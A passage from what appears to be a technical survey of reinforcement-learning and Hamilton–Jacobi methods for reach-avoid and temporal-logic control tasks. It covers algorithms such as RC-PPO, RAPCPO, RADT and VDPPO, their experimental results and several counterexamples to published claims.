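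The experiments used an air taxi with 18 state dimensions and a tractor that has to pull up beside a moving combine harvester and keep pace with it. From 1,000 starting states in the learned set, the air taxi reached its target and stayed there in 93% of runs, and the tractor did so in 99.3%. With a plain reach-avoid policy, the rates were 0% and 73.5%, although both vehicles reached the target safely in at least 98.9% of runs. The air taxi flew straight through the target under that policy because it is fast and brakes weakly.

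Chenevert and colleagues state that the two-step method finds every state from which the task is possible, even against an adversarial disturbance. This is true without a disturbance but can be false with one. Suppose a gust can push a boat off its berth only once, after which the boat drifts to a sheltered berth and stays there. Whatever the wind does, the boat eventually stays in a berth forever. But the first berth isn't in the stay set, because the gust may still come, and if the wind never blows, the boat never reaches the sheltered berth. The two-step method therefore counts the first berth as a failure. This error is conservative, since any state that the exact method accepts is a real success.

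### Settling down on a budget

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) requires the system to stay safe forever while its distance to the goal tends to zero. The convergence condition is slightly weaker than FG r, because a system that halves its distance at every step may never reach the goal. In LTL, the whole requirement amounts to G q together with FG "within ε of the goal" for every ε above zero. Disturbances can prevent a system from converging to a single point, so the stabilise-avoid method of Li and colleagues aims for a small region around the point.

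In So and Fan's formulation, each step has a cost l(x) that is positive outside the goal and zero inside it. If the total cost over an infinite run is finite, the cost per step must tend to zero, so the system approaches the goal. The problem is then to minimise this total while keeping the system safe at every step.

RL programs often handle such a constraint with a penalty weight that grows until the violations stop. From some states a violation is unavoidable, so the weight keeps growing and training neglects the goal or becomes unstable. So and Fan instead give the system a cost budget z and score a run by the smaller of its lowest safety margin and the budget left at the end. The Bellman equation is

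V(x, z) = min { q(x), max over u of V(next state, z − l(x)) }.

The program learns a policy for a range of budgets. For each state x, it then finds the smallest budget z with V(x, z) ≥ 0 and follows the policy for that budget.

In the hardest test, a simulated F-16 with 17 state dimensions had to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground inside a corridor 400 feet wide. The comparison methods were versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training policies.

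| Method | Runs without a violation | Runs that settled at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, fixed penalty weight of 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, adaptive penalty weight | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| So and Fan, budget fixed at 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| So and Fan, budget fixed at 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| So and Fan, smallest sufficient budget | 82.3% | 84.3% |

It may have been impossible for any controller to succeed from some of the random starting states. The table also counts safe runs and settled runs separately, so the share of runs in the last row that were both could be anywhere from 67% to 82%.

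### Reaching the target cheaply

In So and Fan's method, the cost is a means of making the system settle. In other tasks the cost matters for its own sake, as when a drone has to save its battery. The usual approach is to maximize a reward for arriving, minus a penalty for crashing, minus w times the fuel used, where w is a weight. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) gives a small example in which no value of w works.

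For example, a drone might make deliveries from two airfields, A and B. From A, it can fly to a near pad, which uses 10 units of fuel and earns a reward of 10, or to a far pad, which uses 20 units and earns 20. From B, it can fly to the only pad, which uses 30 units and earns 20, or stay on the ground. To make every delivery with the least fuel, the drone should fly to the near pad from A and to the only pad from B.

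| Weight w | A, near pad | A, far pad | B, fly | B, stay on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | **10** | **5** | 0 |
| 1.5 | **−5** | −10 | −25 | **0** |

The drone at A picks the near pad only if w is above 1, and the drone at B takes off only if w is below 2/3, so no value of w produces both choices. The crash penalty makes no difference, because none of these options ends in a crash. A limit on average fuel doesn't help either. If half the flights start at each airfield and the limit is 20 units, the policy with the highest reward always sends A's drone to the far pad and skips a third of B's deliveries.

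The example depends on the pads having different rewards. With a reward of 20 at every pad, w = 0.5 would give the right choice at both airfields. But discounting brings the problem back. Suppose every arrival earns a reward of 100, γ is 0.99, and all the fuel is counted at take-off, so it isn't discounted. From A, a 10-step route takes 20 units of fuel and a 50-step route takes 10. Their discounted rewards are 90.4 and 60.5, so the drone picks the route that uses less fuel only if w is above 2.99. From B, the only route takes 50 steps and 30 units, so the drone takes off only if w is below 2.02. No w meets both conditions, and a higher reward wouldn't help, because only its ratio to w matters.

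So and colleagues build the cost into the target instead. Their method, RC-PPO, works as follows.

1. Add a flag y to the state. It starts at −1 and changes permanently to 1 if the system is ever unsafe.
2. Add the remaining budget z, which starts at z₀ and falls by the cost of each action.
3. Define a new target, which requires the system to be in the old target with y = −1 and z ≥ 0. Its margin is min{r(x), −Cy, z}, where C is a positive constant.
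4. Train a policy and a value function to reach the new target, with z₀ drawn at random from a chosen range in each run.
5. From the actual starting state, find the smallest z₀ for which the value is at least zero, and follow the policy for that budget.

The last step uses bisection, which halves the range of possible budgets at each trial. At airfield B, with a range from 0 to 40, the search tests 20 units, which is too few, then 30, which is enough, then 25, and so on until it converges on 30. A network can also learn the best budget for every state in advance, so that the system doesn't have to search while it runs.

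Training uses the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues, which can miss distant successes if the margin on arrival is small. To avoid this, So and colleagues set r to 300 throughout the target. This doesn't change the margin's third term, the leftover budget, which is close to zero in the lowest-cost successful run, so the search can settle on a larger budget than necessary.

On six simulated tasks, RC-PPO reached the target about as often as the best existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost. To swing a pendulum upright, it rocked the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, which took longer but used less effort. In a city with a simulated wind field, it let the wind carry a quadrotor before turning towards the target. RC-PPO also achieved a better trade-off between cost and success than ordinary PPO did with any of the many combinations of rewards and penalties tested.

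RC-PPO's theory assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When So and colleagues added a large amount of noise to the pendulum's controls, RC-PPO's cost rose from 35 to 133, while the next-best method's was 150. RC-PPO can also give the same value to two policies that both miss the target, even if only one of them crashes.

For a fixed budget, the task is the LTL formula F g, where g means "in the new target". "Arrive safely on at most 30 units of fuel" is true or false of a single trajectory, but whether a trajectory satisfies "arrive safely on as little fuel as possible" depends on how it compares with all the others. LTL cannot express such a comparison, so the search over budgets has to take place outside the formula.

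### Low cost with a required chance of success

When outcomes are random, a budget that is enough on one run may be too small on the next. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) minimise average cost among policies that satisfy q U r with probability at least p. If no policy can achieve p, they maximise the probability instead. LTL cannot express the threshold p or the average cost, because both describe a distribution of trajectories.

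To estimate the probability, they use what they call a *reach-avoid probability certificate*, a function that is never higher than the policy's true chance of success. Let r be 1 in the target and negative elsewhere, and let q be −1 in the unsafe set and 1 elsewhere. For a given policy, the equation

V(x) = min { q(x), max { r(x), γ · expected V(next state) } }

has a single solution, and wherever V is positive, the chance of success is at least V. A max–min recursion with an expectation in it doesn't do this for arbitrary margins, but it does for these, for the following reason.

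1. Outside the target r is negative, so if V is positive there, it can't come from r and is at most γ times the average next value.
2. Replacing every negative next value with 0 can only raise that average.
3. Repeating this along the trajectory shows that V is at most the average of a payoff that is γᵀ for a run that arrives safely after T steps and 0 for any other run.
4. Since γᵀ is at most 1, this average can't exceed the chance of success.

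The bound can be loose. For the robot that always takes the ramp to the dock, the true chance from the yard is 8/9 (about 0.89), but the bound with γ = 0.99 is 0.76. As γ approaches 1, the bound rises only to 0.78, because the ditch counts as −1 instead of 0. Distance loosens the bound more. If a robot is certain to arrive after exactly 100 steps, the bound with γ = 0.99 is only 0.37.

Pan and colleagues correct for distance by dividing V by φ, the average of γᵀ over successful runs, but they don't claim that the ratio is a certified bound. By step 3, it would be a certified bound if V and φ were exact. During training, however, both are neural network estimates, and the ratio can exceed the true probability if the estimate of φ is too low. A policy trained this way therefore has no guarantee, unlike the policies that Žikelić and colleagues verified against a model.

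The algorithm, RAPCPO, uses this ratio to divide the states into two groups. Where the estimate is below p, training aims only to raise the chance of success. Where it is at least p, training also aims to lower the cost, and if the two aims pull the network's weights in opposing directions, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each adjustment.

All the main experiments used p = 0.5. With 10% random noise added to the actions, a simulated hopping robot reached its target safely in 94% of runs and a running robot in 80%. Pan and colleagues report lower costs and higher success rates on these two tasks than any earlier method they tried, including RC-PPO with twice as much training. They also tested a version that gets no signal until it reaches the target, like the discounted certificates of Xue and Ong, and it succeeded in only 32% and 44% of runs. In RAPCPO, the negative values of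 r outside the target can vary with distance, so the program can learn before it first reaches the target.

With the threshold p set to 0, the hopping robot barely moved, since standing still incurs almost no cost. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose steeply and the success rate hardly improved.

### Targets and unsafe regions as prompts

All the methods so far learn for a fixed unsafe set. Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, train a network that takes both the goal and the regions to avoid as inputs. Their Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer (RADT) predicts the next action from a sequence of past states and actions, much as a language model predicts the next word. A prompt before the sequence gives the position and size of each region to avoid, then the goal. Since the prompt can vary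 in length, a user can add regions without retraining.

RADT learns offline, from a fixed collection of recorded runs, and has no reward function. The recordings come from a policy that moves at random, so hardly any of them show good behaviour. To make them useful, Li and Zitnik relabel each run, treating its last state as its goal, as in the hindsight experience replay that Manganaris and colleagues used. They also invent regions to avoid and store the run twice, once with regions that it missed and once with regions that it entered. A marker in the prompt shows whether the run avoided the regions. In use, the marker is always set to "avoided". When Li and Zitnik removed the marker, the share of time that a robot arm spent in the forbidden region rose from 5% to 63%.

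Li and Zitnik tested RADT on 12 configurations outside its training range. In four, a robot arm had to avoid a box wider than 0.16, the maximum width in training. In the other eight, an agent in one of three mazes had to avoid more regions than the three it had trained with. The strongest competitor, AM-Lag, learns from rewards and costs, and Li and Zitnik retrained it for every configuration. In the table, "inside" is the average share of time steps spent in a forbidden region, and "arrived" is the share of runs that reached the goal.

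| Configuration | RADT inside | RADT arrived | AM-Lag inside | AM-Lag arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, box width 0.18 | 10.7% | 97.8% | 11.0% | 95.0% |
| Arm, box width 0.20 | 16.4% | 98.3% | 25.5% | 95.5% |
| Arm, box width 0.22 | 24.7% | 98.9% | 38.7% | 94.4% |
| Arm, box width 0.24 | 40.9% | 100% | 45.7% | 96.4% |
| U-shaped maze, 4 regions | 7.0% | 86.5% | 7.5% | 73.8% |
| U-shaped maze, 5 regions | 8.8% | 85.3% | 10.1% | 76.0% |
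| U-shaped maze, 6 regions | 10.4% | 84.3% | 11.3% | 73.8% |
| U-shaped maze, 7 regions | 12.7% | 83.2% | 12.7% | 77.7% |
| Maze with 2 dead ends, 5 regions | 4.9% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 80.8% |
| Maze with 2 dead ends, 7 regions | 7.0% | 92.2% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
| Maze with 4 dead ends, 5 regions | 5.4% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 79.2% |
| Maze with 4 dead ends, 7 regions | 6.5% | 86.0% | 6.0% | 81.5% |

RADT reached the goal more often in all 12 and spent more time in forbidden regions in only two, although many of the differences are small. It avoided forbidden regions less well than the retrained AM-Lag when the U-shaped maze had 15 or 20 of them.

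These figures don't measure success at the reach-avoid objective, because a run that passes through a forbidden region can still count as having arrived. On two of the mazes, Li and Zitnik also ran a stricter test in which entering a region ended the run as a failure. Under this test, RADT failed in 59% of runs and AM-Lag in 56% in the U-shaped maze with seven regions. The formula closest to RADT's task is q U r, but RADT treats avoidance as a preference. LTL cannot minimise the share of time spent in a region, just as it cannot minimise fuel.

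Li and Zitnik chose this because some regions are unavoidable. They also applied RADT to a model of 15 genes in the developing mouse heart, where the task is to move a cell from one pattern of gene activity to another. They first ran RADT with nothing to avoid, then listed the intermediate state it had visited most in the prompt as one to avoid. From one starting state, RADT found longer routes that always bypassed that state. From another, every run still passed through it, but RADT spent fewer steps there. A strict reach-avoid solver would report only that the task is impossible from the second starting state.

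RADT has this flexibility but lacks the guarantees of the value-based methods. It has no value function whose sign shows whether a task is possible from a given state, and it gives no lower bound on the probability of success. Its prompt also holds only one goal, so a task with several stages needs another program to supply the goals in order.

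## Exact decomposition into reach-avoid values, from 2025

An agent that receives its goals one at a time, as RADT does, can complete one goal in a way that makes the next impossible. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found a way to define each goal that provably prevents this for a large class of LTL formulas. Each goal then becomes the target of an ordinary reach-avoid problem.

### Logic operators as operations on sets

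*Signal Temporal Logic meets Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a 2018 paper by Chen, Tam and colleagues, was a forerunner of their work. It matched each operator of *signal temporal logic* (STL), a relative of LTL, with an operation on sets of states. STL's propositions are inequalities such as r(x) ≥ 0, and its operators have time windows, so F_[2,5] r means that r(x) ≥ 0 holds at some moment between two and five seconds from now.

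| Formula | Set of states |
|---|---|
| φ ∧ ψ | the overlap of the sets for φ and ψ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the two sets together |
| ¬φ | everything outside the set for φ |
| φ U_[a,b] ψ | states from which the controller can reach the ψ set during the window and stay in the φ set until then, whatever the disturbance does |
| G_[a,b] φ | states from which the controller can stay in the φ set throughout the window |

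For "until", the method treats the target as empty outside the time window and solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for moving targets. For a nested formula, the set for the inner formula becomes the target for the outer one.

The rule for "and" is exact if φ and ψ describe only the current state. If they describe the future, the overlap can include states such as A5 in the loading bay, from which the system can satisfy either formula but not both. Chen and colleagues deal with such conflicts when they construct the controller. For each formula, they compute the set of all controls that guarantee it, so that one part of the calculation doesn't choose a control that another part rules out. They tested the method in simulations and in robot experiments that imitated driving scenarios.

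### What a subgoal has to include

Let V[p](x) be the value of a formula p, meaning the best margin score for p that any sequence of actions can achieve from x. On a single trajectory, the score for "p and p′" is simply the lower of the two scores. For the best scores, there is only an inequality:

V[p ∧ p′](x) ≤ min { V[p](x), V[p′](x) }.

The left side is lower when no single plan scores at least as high as the right side on both formulas. The canoeist, for example, can cross the river or miss the rock, but not both.

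The same difficulty affects tasks with several stages. Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and then go to a door, written F(k ∧ F d). There are two keys, and the nearer one is in a room that the robot can enter but not leave. If its subgoal is "reach a key", the robot goes to the nearer key and gets stuck. The subgoal should be "reach a key from which the door is still reachable". With margins of 1 for true and −1 for false, the target margin for this subgoal at each state is the smaller of the key margin at that state and the best door margin the robot can achieve from there.

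| Place | Margin for "at a key" | Value of "eventually at the door" | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Nearer key | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Farther key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the farther key counts as a target, so an ordinary reach solver sends the robot there. The third column gives the *continuation value*, the value of the rest of the task from the state where the robot completes the subgoal. The single-subgoal agents GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL are myopic because they choose their next move without using this value.

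Sharpless, So and colleagues give four rules for splitting a value into simpler ones. Here r and q are conditions on the current state, and p and p′ can be temporal formulas.

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| p ∨ p′ | max { V[p](x), V[p′](x) } |
| X p | max over u of V[p](next state) |
| r ∧ p | min { r(x), V[p](x) } |
| q U p | the reach-avoid value with safety margin q and target margin V[p] |

To see why the last rule works, suppose the system completes the "until" at step t. The actions before t determine the state x_t and the safety margins until then. The actions after t affect only the score for p, so the best score they can achieve is V[p](x_t). Choosing t and the earlier actions is then a reach-avoid problem. Applying the rule repeatedly turns a nested "until" formula into a reach-avoid chain. The rule also turns FG r into a reach problem whose target is the stay set.

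The paper states the "until" rule for any formula on the left, but the rule can fail if that formula is temporal. Suppose a robot can enter either of two rooms but can't leave the one it enters, with *a* in one room and *b* in the other. The formula (F *a*) U (F *b*) requires the robot to visit both, so its true value is −1. The rule replaces F *b* with its value at the start, which is 1, and the robot can then score 1 by entering the room with *a*. The later theorems avoid this problem because their conditions on the left of an "until" concern only the current state.

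### Two objectives at once

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues began in 2025 with two tasks that combine a pair of objectives. One is reach-always-avoid, F r ∧ G q. Its value is the ordinary reach-avoid value with safety margin q and target margin

min { r(x), V[G q](x) }.

The system must reach a state from which it can stay safe forever. In the loading bay, B4 has r = 0.5, but the belt carries the robot from there into the oil, so V[G q] and the new target margin are both −0.5 at B4. No other cell has a positive r, so the task is impossible from every cell.

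The other task is *reach-reach*, F r₁ ∧ F r₂, in which the system has to visit two targets in either order. Its value is a reach value with target margin

max { min { r₁(x), V[F r₂](x) }, min { r₂(x), V[F r₁](x) } }.

This margin is non-negative where the system is at one target and can still reach the other. Suppose a delivery van has to stop at a bank and a post office, and a one-way street lets it drive from the bank to the post office but not back. The target margin is then positive at the bank and negative at the post office, so the solver finds the right order without trying both orders.

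Their algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, learns the simpler values and the combined value at the same time, using a separate pair of networks for each. It computes the target margin of the combined task from the current estimates of the simpler values. Training runs for the simpler tasks start from states that the combined policy has visited. Otherwise, the avoid policy might learn to stay safe in a part of the environment irrelevant to the target.

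Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues compared DOHJ-PPO with ten other algorithms on simulated hopping and running robots, a simulated F-16 and a navigation task. The ten included both RC-PPO and the reach-avoid method of Hsu and colleagues, as well as several methods that combine objectives through penalty weights. Across 1,000 test runs, DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate in every task. Most of the others often achieved one of the two objectives, but few achieved both in the harder environments.

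The theorems assume that each action has only one possible outcome, so the researchers also added random noise to the running robot's velocities. In the reach-always-avoid task, with noise up to the moderate level, DOHJ-PPO's peak success rate was 8% to 22% above the next-best method's. At the highest noise level, all the methods did equally badly. In the reach-reach task, DOHJ-PPO led by more than 30% at every noise level except the moderate one, where it led by more than 15%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they don't show how reliably the algorithm reaches such rates.

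### Several untils at once

In 2026, Sharpless, So and colleagues extended this result to any number of "until" formulas together with a permanent safety condition:

p = (q₁ U r₁) ∧ … ∧ (q_N U r_N) ∧ G q.

They proved that V[p] is the value of a single reach-avoid problem with

- safety margin min { q, q₁, …, q_N }, and
- target margin max over i of min { r_i, V[p₋ᵢ] },

where p₋ᵢ is p without q_i U r_i. In words, the system must reach any one of the targets while keeping all the safety conditions, and must arrive at a state from which it can still do the rest. Once it has reached r_i, the condition q_i no longer applies. Each V[p₋ᵢ] is a value of the same kind with one "until" fewer, so the theorem also applies to it.

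With two untils and no permanent condition, the proof starts from a logical identity:

(q₁ U r₁) ∧ (q₂ U r₂) = (q₁ ∧ q₂) U [ (r₁ ∧ (q₂ U r₂)) ∨ (r₂ ∧ (q₁ U r₁)) ].

1. Suppose the left side is true. Then r₁ holds at some step t₁ with q₁ true until then, and r₂ holds at some step t₂ with q₂ true until then. Let t be the earlier of the two steps. Both q₁ and q₂ are true until t. If t = t₁, then r₁ holds at t, and q₂ U r₂ is true from t onwards, because r₂ is still to come at t₂ and q₂ holds until it does. If t = t₂, the same reasoning applies with the numbers exchanged. So the right side is true.
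2. Now suppose the right side is true because r₁ and q₂ U r₂ hold at some step t, with q₁ and q₂ true until then. Reaching r₁ at t makes q₁ U r₁ true from the start. Since q₂ is true until t and then until r₂ arrives, q₂ U r₂ is also true from the start. Again, the other case is the same with the numbers exchanged.
3. Both steps still work if "true" means "has a margin of at least c", for any number c. The two sides therefore have the same score on every trajectory, and so the same value.
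4. The rules for "until", "or" and "and" now apply to the right side. They give a reach-avoid problem with safety margin min { q₁, q₂ } and target margin max { min { r₁, V[q₂ U r₂] }, min { r₂, V[q₁ U r₁] } }.

The argument holds whether or not the safety conditions include the arrival step. Adding one "until" at a time extends it to any N.

The continuation value depends on which targets remain but not on the order in which the system visited the others. The calculation therefore needs 2^N − 1 values, one for each non-empty set of remaining targets, instead of one for each of the N! possible orders.

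| Targets N | Values, 2^N − 1 | Orders, N! |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3,628,800 |

A permanent safety condition adds one more value, for staying safe after the last target. The number of values still doubles with each new target. Sharpless, So and colleagues compare this growth to the travelling salesman problem and point out that automata for the same tasks grow exponentially too. If the task fixes the order of the targets, N values are enough.

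### Tasks that never end

The formula G(q U r) requires the system to stay safe and keep returning to the target forever. There is no last visit from which to work backwards, but after each visit the remaining task is the same as the original one:

G(q U r) = q U (r ∧ X G(q U r)).

Its value is therefore a reach-avoid value whose target margin depends on that same value. The system must reach the target in a way that lets it do the same again from the next state.

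With several targets, the calculation goes round them in a loop. Let V_i be the value when r_i is the next target, and let q be the smallest of the safety margins q_j. Then V_i is the reach-avoid value with safety margin q and target margin

min { r_i(x), max over u of V_{i+1}(next state) },

where target 1 follows target N. Any order of the targets gives the same value, because a system that visits all of them infinitely often also visits them infinitely often in that order, with other visits in between.

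On a small problem, a program can find this value by counting visits. For a single target, let V_k be the best score for visiting it k times. If a cart has enough battery for three laps, V₁, V₂ and V₃ are positive and V₄ is negative. Sharpless, So and colleagues prove that V_k falls to the true value as k grows if the system has finitely many states or finitely many actions. The result also holds if the available actions form a closed and bounded set and the next state depends continuously on the action.

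RL needs a contraction instead, and the discounted reach-avoid equation of Hsu and colleagues doesn't provide one here. The target margin appears on its right-hand side in both the term weighted by 1 − γ and the term weighted by γ. In a loop, that margin depends on V, so raising every estimate by D can raise the right-hand side by (1 − γ)D + γD = D. For example, if a robot is always safe and always in the target, with r = q = 1, the true value is 1, but every constant up to 1 solves the equation.

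Sharpless, So and colleagues therefore introduce the *reach-avoid-loop* equation, which leaves V out of the term with weight 1 − γ:

V_i(x) = (1 − γ) min { r_i, q } + γ · min { q, max { V_i⁺, min { r_i, V_{i+1}⁺ } } },

where V⁺ stands for max over u of V(next state). The update is a contraction, so the solution is unique. For the robot that is always in the target, it is 1.

They also state that the solution tends to the true value as γ approaches 1, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose a robot drives round a circular track with three cells, one of which is the target. It is always safe, with q = 1 everywhere, and r is 1 in the target and −1 in the other two cells. The robot returns to the target forever, so the true value is 1. With only one target, V_{i+1} is the same as V_i, and the maximum in the equation is simply V⁺. The equation becomes

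V(x) = (1 − γ) r(x) + γV⁺(x),

which is an ordinary discounted sum of rewards. At the target, V is −0.26 for γ = 0.9 and tends to −1/3 as γ approaches 1, which is the average of r around the track. A track of six cells with two targets on opposite sides gives the same limit. The proof in an earlier version of the paper applies the limit theorem for reach-avoid problems to each V_i separately, as if the next value in the loop were already correct.

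The error affects the sign of the value more than the choice of actions. On this track, a robot that never reached the target would have a value of −1, and any robot that keeps returning averages more than −1. So with γ close to 1 and two-valued margins like these, which the researchers used in most of their experiments, the policy with the highest value still keeps returning. But a negative value no longer shows that the task is impossible. The researchers note that discounting favours shorter loops, as an average of r would.

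The theorems cover formulas that use "and" to combine untils that must be completed once, untils that must be completed again and again, and conditions that must always hold. The four rules also apply to some formulas outside this pattern, including nested ones.

### One network for all the values

DOHJ-PPO would need more than a thousand pairs of networks for a task with ten targets. VDPPO, the algorithm of Sharpless, So and colleagues, uses one network for all the values and another for all the policies. Each network receives the state and a code for the part of the task that remains. A separate program first rewrites the formula and lists the values it needs and the dependencies among them.

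In every round of training, VDPPO collects runs for all parts of the task. It updates each value with the avoid, reach-avoid or reach-avoid-loop equation, using the current estimates of the values it depends on. Once deployed, the agent switches to the policy for the rest of the task when it completes a subgoal. A companion paper, *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026), works out when such switches are optimal.

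Sharpless, So and colleagues also tested a version with separate networks for each value. It succeeded about as often as the version with shared networks, but training N values took nearly N times as long. Sharing only the policy network raised the success rate, while sharing only the value network lowered it.

They compared VDPPO with four other methods that don't need a model of the system in advance:

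- LCRL, which trains on the product of the environment and an automaton,
- TL-MPPI, which plans by sampling many trajectories and scoring them,
- PPO with the margin score as its reward, and
- the same version of PPO with a memory.

They trained every learning method three times, with different random seeds and the same number of updates, and tested it from 256 starting states. Success meant satisfying the formula within a fixed time.

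Two of the tests used a simple vehicle that accelerates in a plane and has to avoid buildings. In the *breadth* test, the vehicle had to visit N targets in any order. All the methods could reach a single target and did worse as N grew, but VDPPO had the highest success rate throughout. In the *depth* test, the vehicle had to visit the targets in a fixed order, and VDPPO reliably completed chains of up to 128. An earlier version of the paper compared VDPPO only with LCRL and TL-MPPI, which each succeeded at most 40% of the time with a chain of five. Random exploration is very unlikely to complete a long chain, whereas VDPPO learns each link as a separate problem.

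The earlier version also tested larger teams of vehicles. VDPPO was the only method that solved the task with five agents. The number of targets grew with the number of agents, so this test doesn't separate their effects.

Three harder simulations had between 18 and 39 state dimensions.

| Simulation | State dimensions | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 18 | two delivery robots keep visiting changing addresses and returning to a moving supply truck |
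| Herding | 30 | two herders drive a group of other agents through a gap and keep them in a target area |
| Manipulator | 39 | a robot arm puts a cube in a drawer and leaves the drawer closed |

VDPPO had the highest success rate in all three by a clear margin. On the team tasks, the other methods often became too cautious to make progress. On the manipulator task, some of them did well on the early steps but poorly on the whole sequence.

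These comparisons support the decomposition as a way to learn to satisfy one long formula. They don't show how VDPPO compares with agents that follow subgoals, because the four methods tested didn't include DIRL, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL or ACQL. Unlike VDPPO, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL can follow a new formula without retraining.

### Herding and delivery with real robots

Sharpless, So and colleagues then ran policies for herding and delivery on small Crazyflie drones and a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. In the herding task, one drone and the Go2 had to drive three "sheep" drones through a narrow gap to a target. The sheep moved only when another robot came near. The formula was

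F(r₀ ∧ F r₁) ∧ FG r_h ∧ G ¬c,

where r₀ means that the herd is in front of the gap, r₁ that it has passed through, r_h that it is at the target, and c that there is a collision.

The drone and the slower Go2 divided the work in a way nobody had programmed. The drone flew through the gap to collect the herd while the Go2 waited on the other side. As the sheep came through, the Go2 moved out of their way and then blocked them from spreading out.

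In the delivery task, two drones had to keep visiting their own targets and keep returning to the Go2 for supplies. Each target jumped to a random place after a visit. Obstacles confined the Go2 to a central area where the drones weren't allowed to fly, so they could meet only along its edge. The formula was

G(F r₁ ∧ F r₂) ∧ GF s₁ ∧ GF s₂ ∧ G ¬(collision ∨ obstacle ∨ no-fly zone),

where r₁ and r₂ mean that a drone is at its target, and s₁ and s₂ that it is with the Go2. The Go2 learned to move towards whichever drone needed it next, and the robots completed their deliveries without a crash. This task relies mainly on the reach-avoid-loop equation, so the policy that came from it was useful even though the equation's values can have the wrong sign. Both tasks are demonstrations, without a success rate over repeated runs.

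### Adding an opponent

When there is an opponent, the same argument no longer justifies the rules for splitting a value, and some ways of splitting it fail. The controller can't choose the best actions for each part of the task separately, because the opponent responds to them.

Suppose a dispatcher puts a robot on one of two shuttles. One goes to the dock and then to the charger, where it stops for good. The other goes to the charger and then to the dock. The robot visits both places either way, so with margins of 1 and −1 the value of F dock ∧ F charger is 1. But the dispatcher can prevent either order by choosing the other shuttle, so each order has value −1, and a program that takes the larger of the two values gets −1. Without an opponent, that calculation would be exact. Hirsch and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, in which a disturbance pushes a point left or right and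 so decides which of two changing targets it reaches first.

The method with continuation values gives the right answer. Whichever place the robot reaches first, it is certain to reach the other from there, so both places have a target margin of 1.

Hirsch and colleagues proved in July 2026 that this holds in general for reach-always-avoid and reach-reach. Their theorems apply in continuous time with a fixed end time and require r and q to be continuous. The hard part is showing that the opponent can keep the controller from doing better than the formula's value. For reach-always-avoid, the proof combines two strategies for the opponent. The opponent plays against the reach-avoid task until the target margin r is at least as large as the value of staying safe, then plays against safety alone. The time of the switch depends only on the past, so the combined strategy is non-anticipative.

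One example of a reach-reach problem is a model of a cell that contains two proteins. Each protein has to exceed a threshold at some time, but the two bind to each other and form an inactive complex. A controller that tries to raise both concentrations at once fails. The reach-reach controller coordinates their production over time and gets each above its threshold, even with bounded errors in the model. It is not yet known which of the four general rules still hold when there is an opponent.

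### Changing constraints and deadlines

In a task that joins several untils with "and", all the safety conditions apply at the start and lapse one by one. This form suits tasks whose constraints don't get stricter over time. If a new constraint begins after an intermediate target, such as when the hospital robot has to avoid the bins after washing, the formula has to be nested. A reach-avoid chain can also handle such a constraint. The second stage's value never exceeds that stage's safety margin, so a sink next to the bins doesn't count as a target for the first stage if the robot would already be breaking the new rule there. Chen, Li and Yin point out that LTL tasks often have this sequential form, because an automaton prescribes the order in which the system must reach labelled regions.

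Deadlines require more care, because the continuation value can depend on how much time has passed. Suppose a robot is four steps from a, and b is six steps beyond a. Consider two tasks with the same windows:

- F_[0,5] (a ∧ F_[0,9] b) gives the robot nine steps from its arrival at a. It needs six, so it succeeds.
- F_[0,5] a ∧ F_[0,9] b gives it nine steps from the start. It needs ten, so it fails.

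In the nested task, the continuation value depends only on where the robot is when it reaches a. In the other task, the value also depends on the time left for b, so the program has to add a clock to the state. The theorems of Hirsch and colleagues allow for this because the margins in them can depend on time. A designer can make r negative outside the permitted window, as long as r changes gradually at the window's edges.

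A clock adds a dimension to the state, so solving on a grid takes much more computation. Neural solvers are an alternative. *An Operator-based Approach to STL* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues from the same year that uses deep reachability analysis to verify STL tasks and construct controllers for them.

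## What a chain of reach-avoid problems cannot express or guarantee

The decomposition theorems give the best score that any sequence of actions can achieve, but they don't show how to find those actions. The obvious way to get them from a correct value function can fail.

### Putting a task off forever

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. At each step, the system can move to either state or stay where it is, and its task is to reach state 1 eventually. It can still succeed after either choice, so both actions always have the highest possible value. A *greedy* policy, which takes any action with the highest value, may therefore choose state 0 every time and never reach state 1. The robot waiting in the yard had the same problem, but this example involves no chance.

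The paper solves this by making the system finish in the shortest time that still allows the best value. A timer in the state counts down by one at each step, and the system has to reach the target before it runs out. For each starting state, the program finds the shortest time limit that gives the same value as the task without a limit. From state 0 that limit is one step. Waiting would use up that step, so the greedy policy for the timed task goes straight to state 1.

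Li and colleagues use a similar method in continuous time and warn that following the gradient of their discounted value function doesn't guarantee arrival in finite time. Their controller needs the value function for every time limit up to the length of the trip, but with a high discount rate the calculation can stop before producing them all. In one test, a point with a top speed of 1 had to reach the stretch between −1 and 1 while staying between −2 and 2. From near the outer edge, this takes one second, or 50 of the program's time steps. With discount rates of 0.5 and 1, the values settled after 78 and 85 steps. With rates of 10 and 100, the calculation stopped after 28 and 6 steps, too early to steer a point from the outer edge.

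### What the policy has to remember

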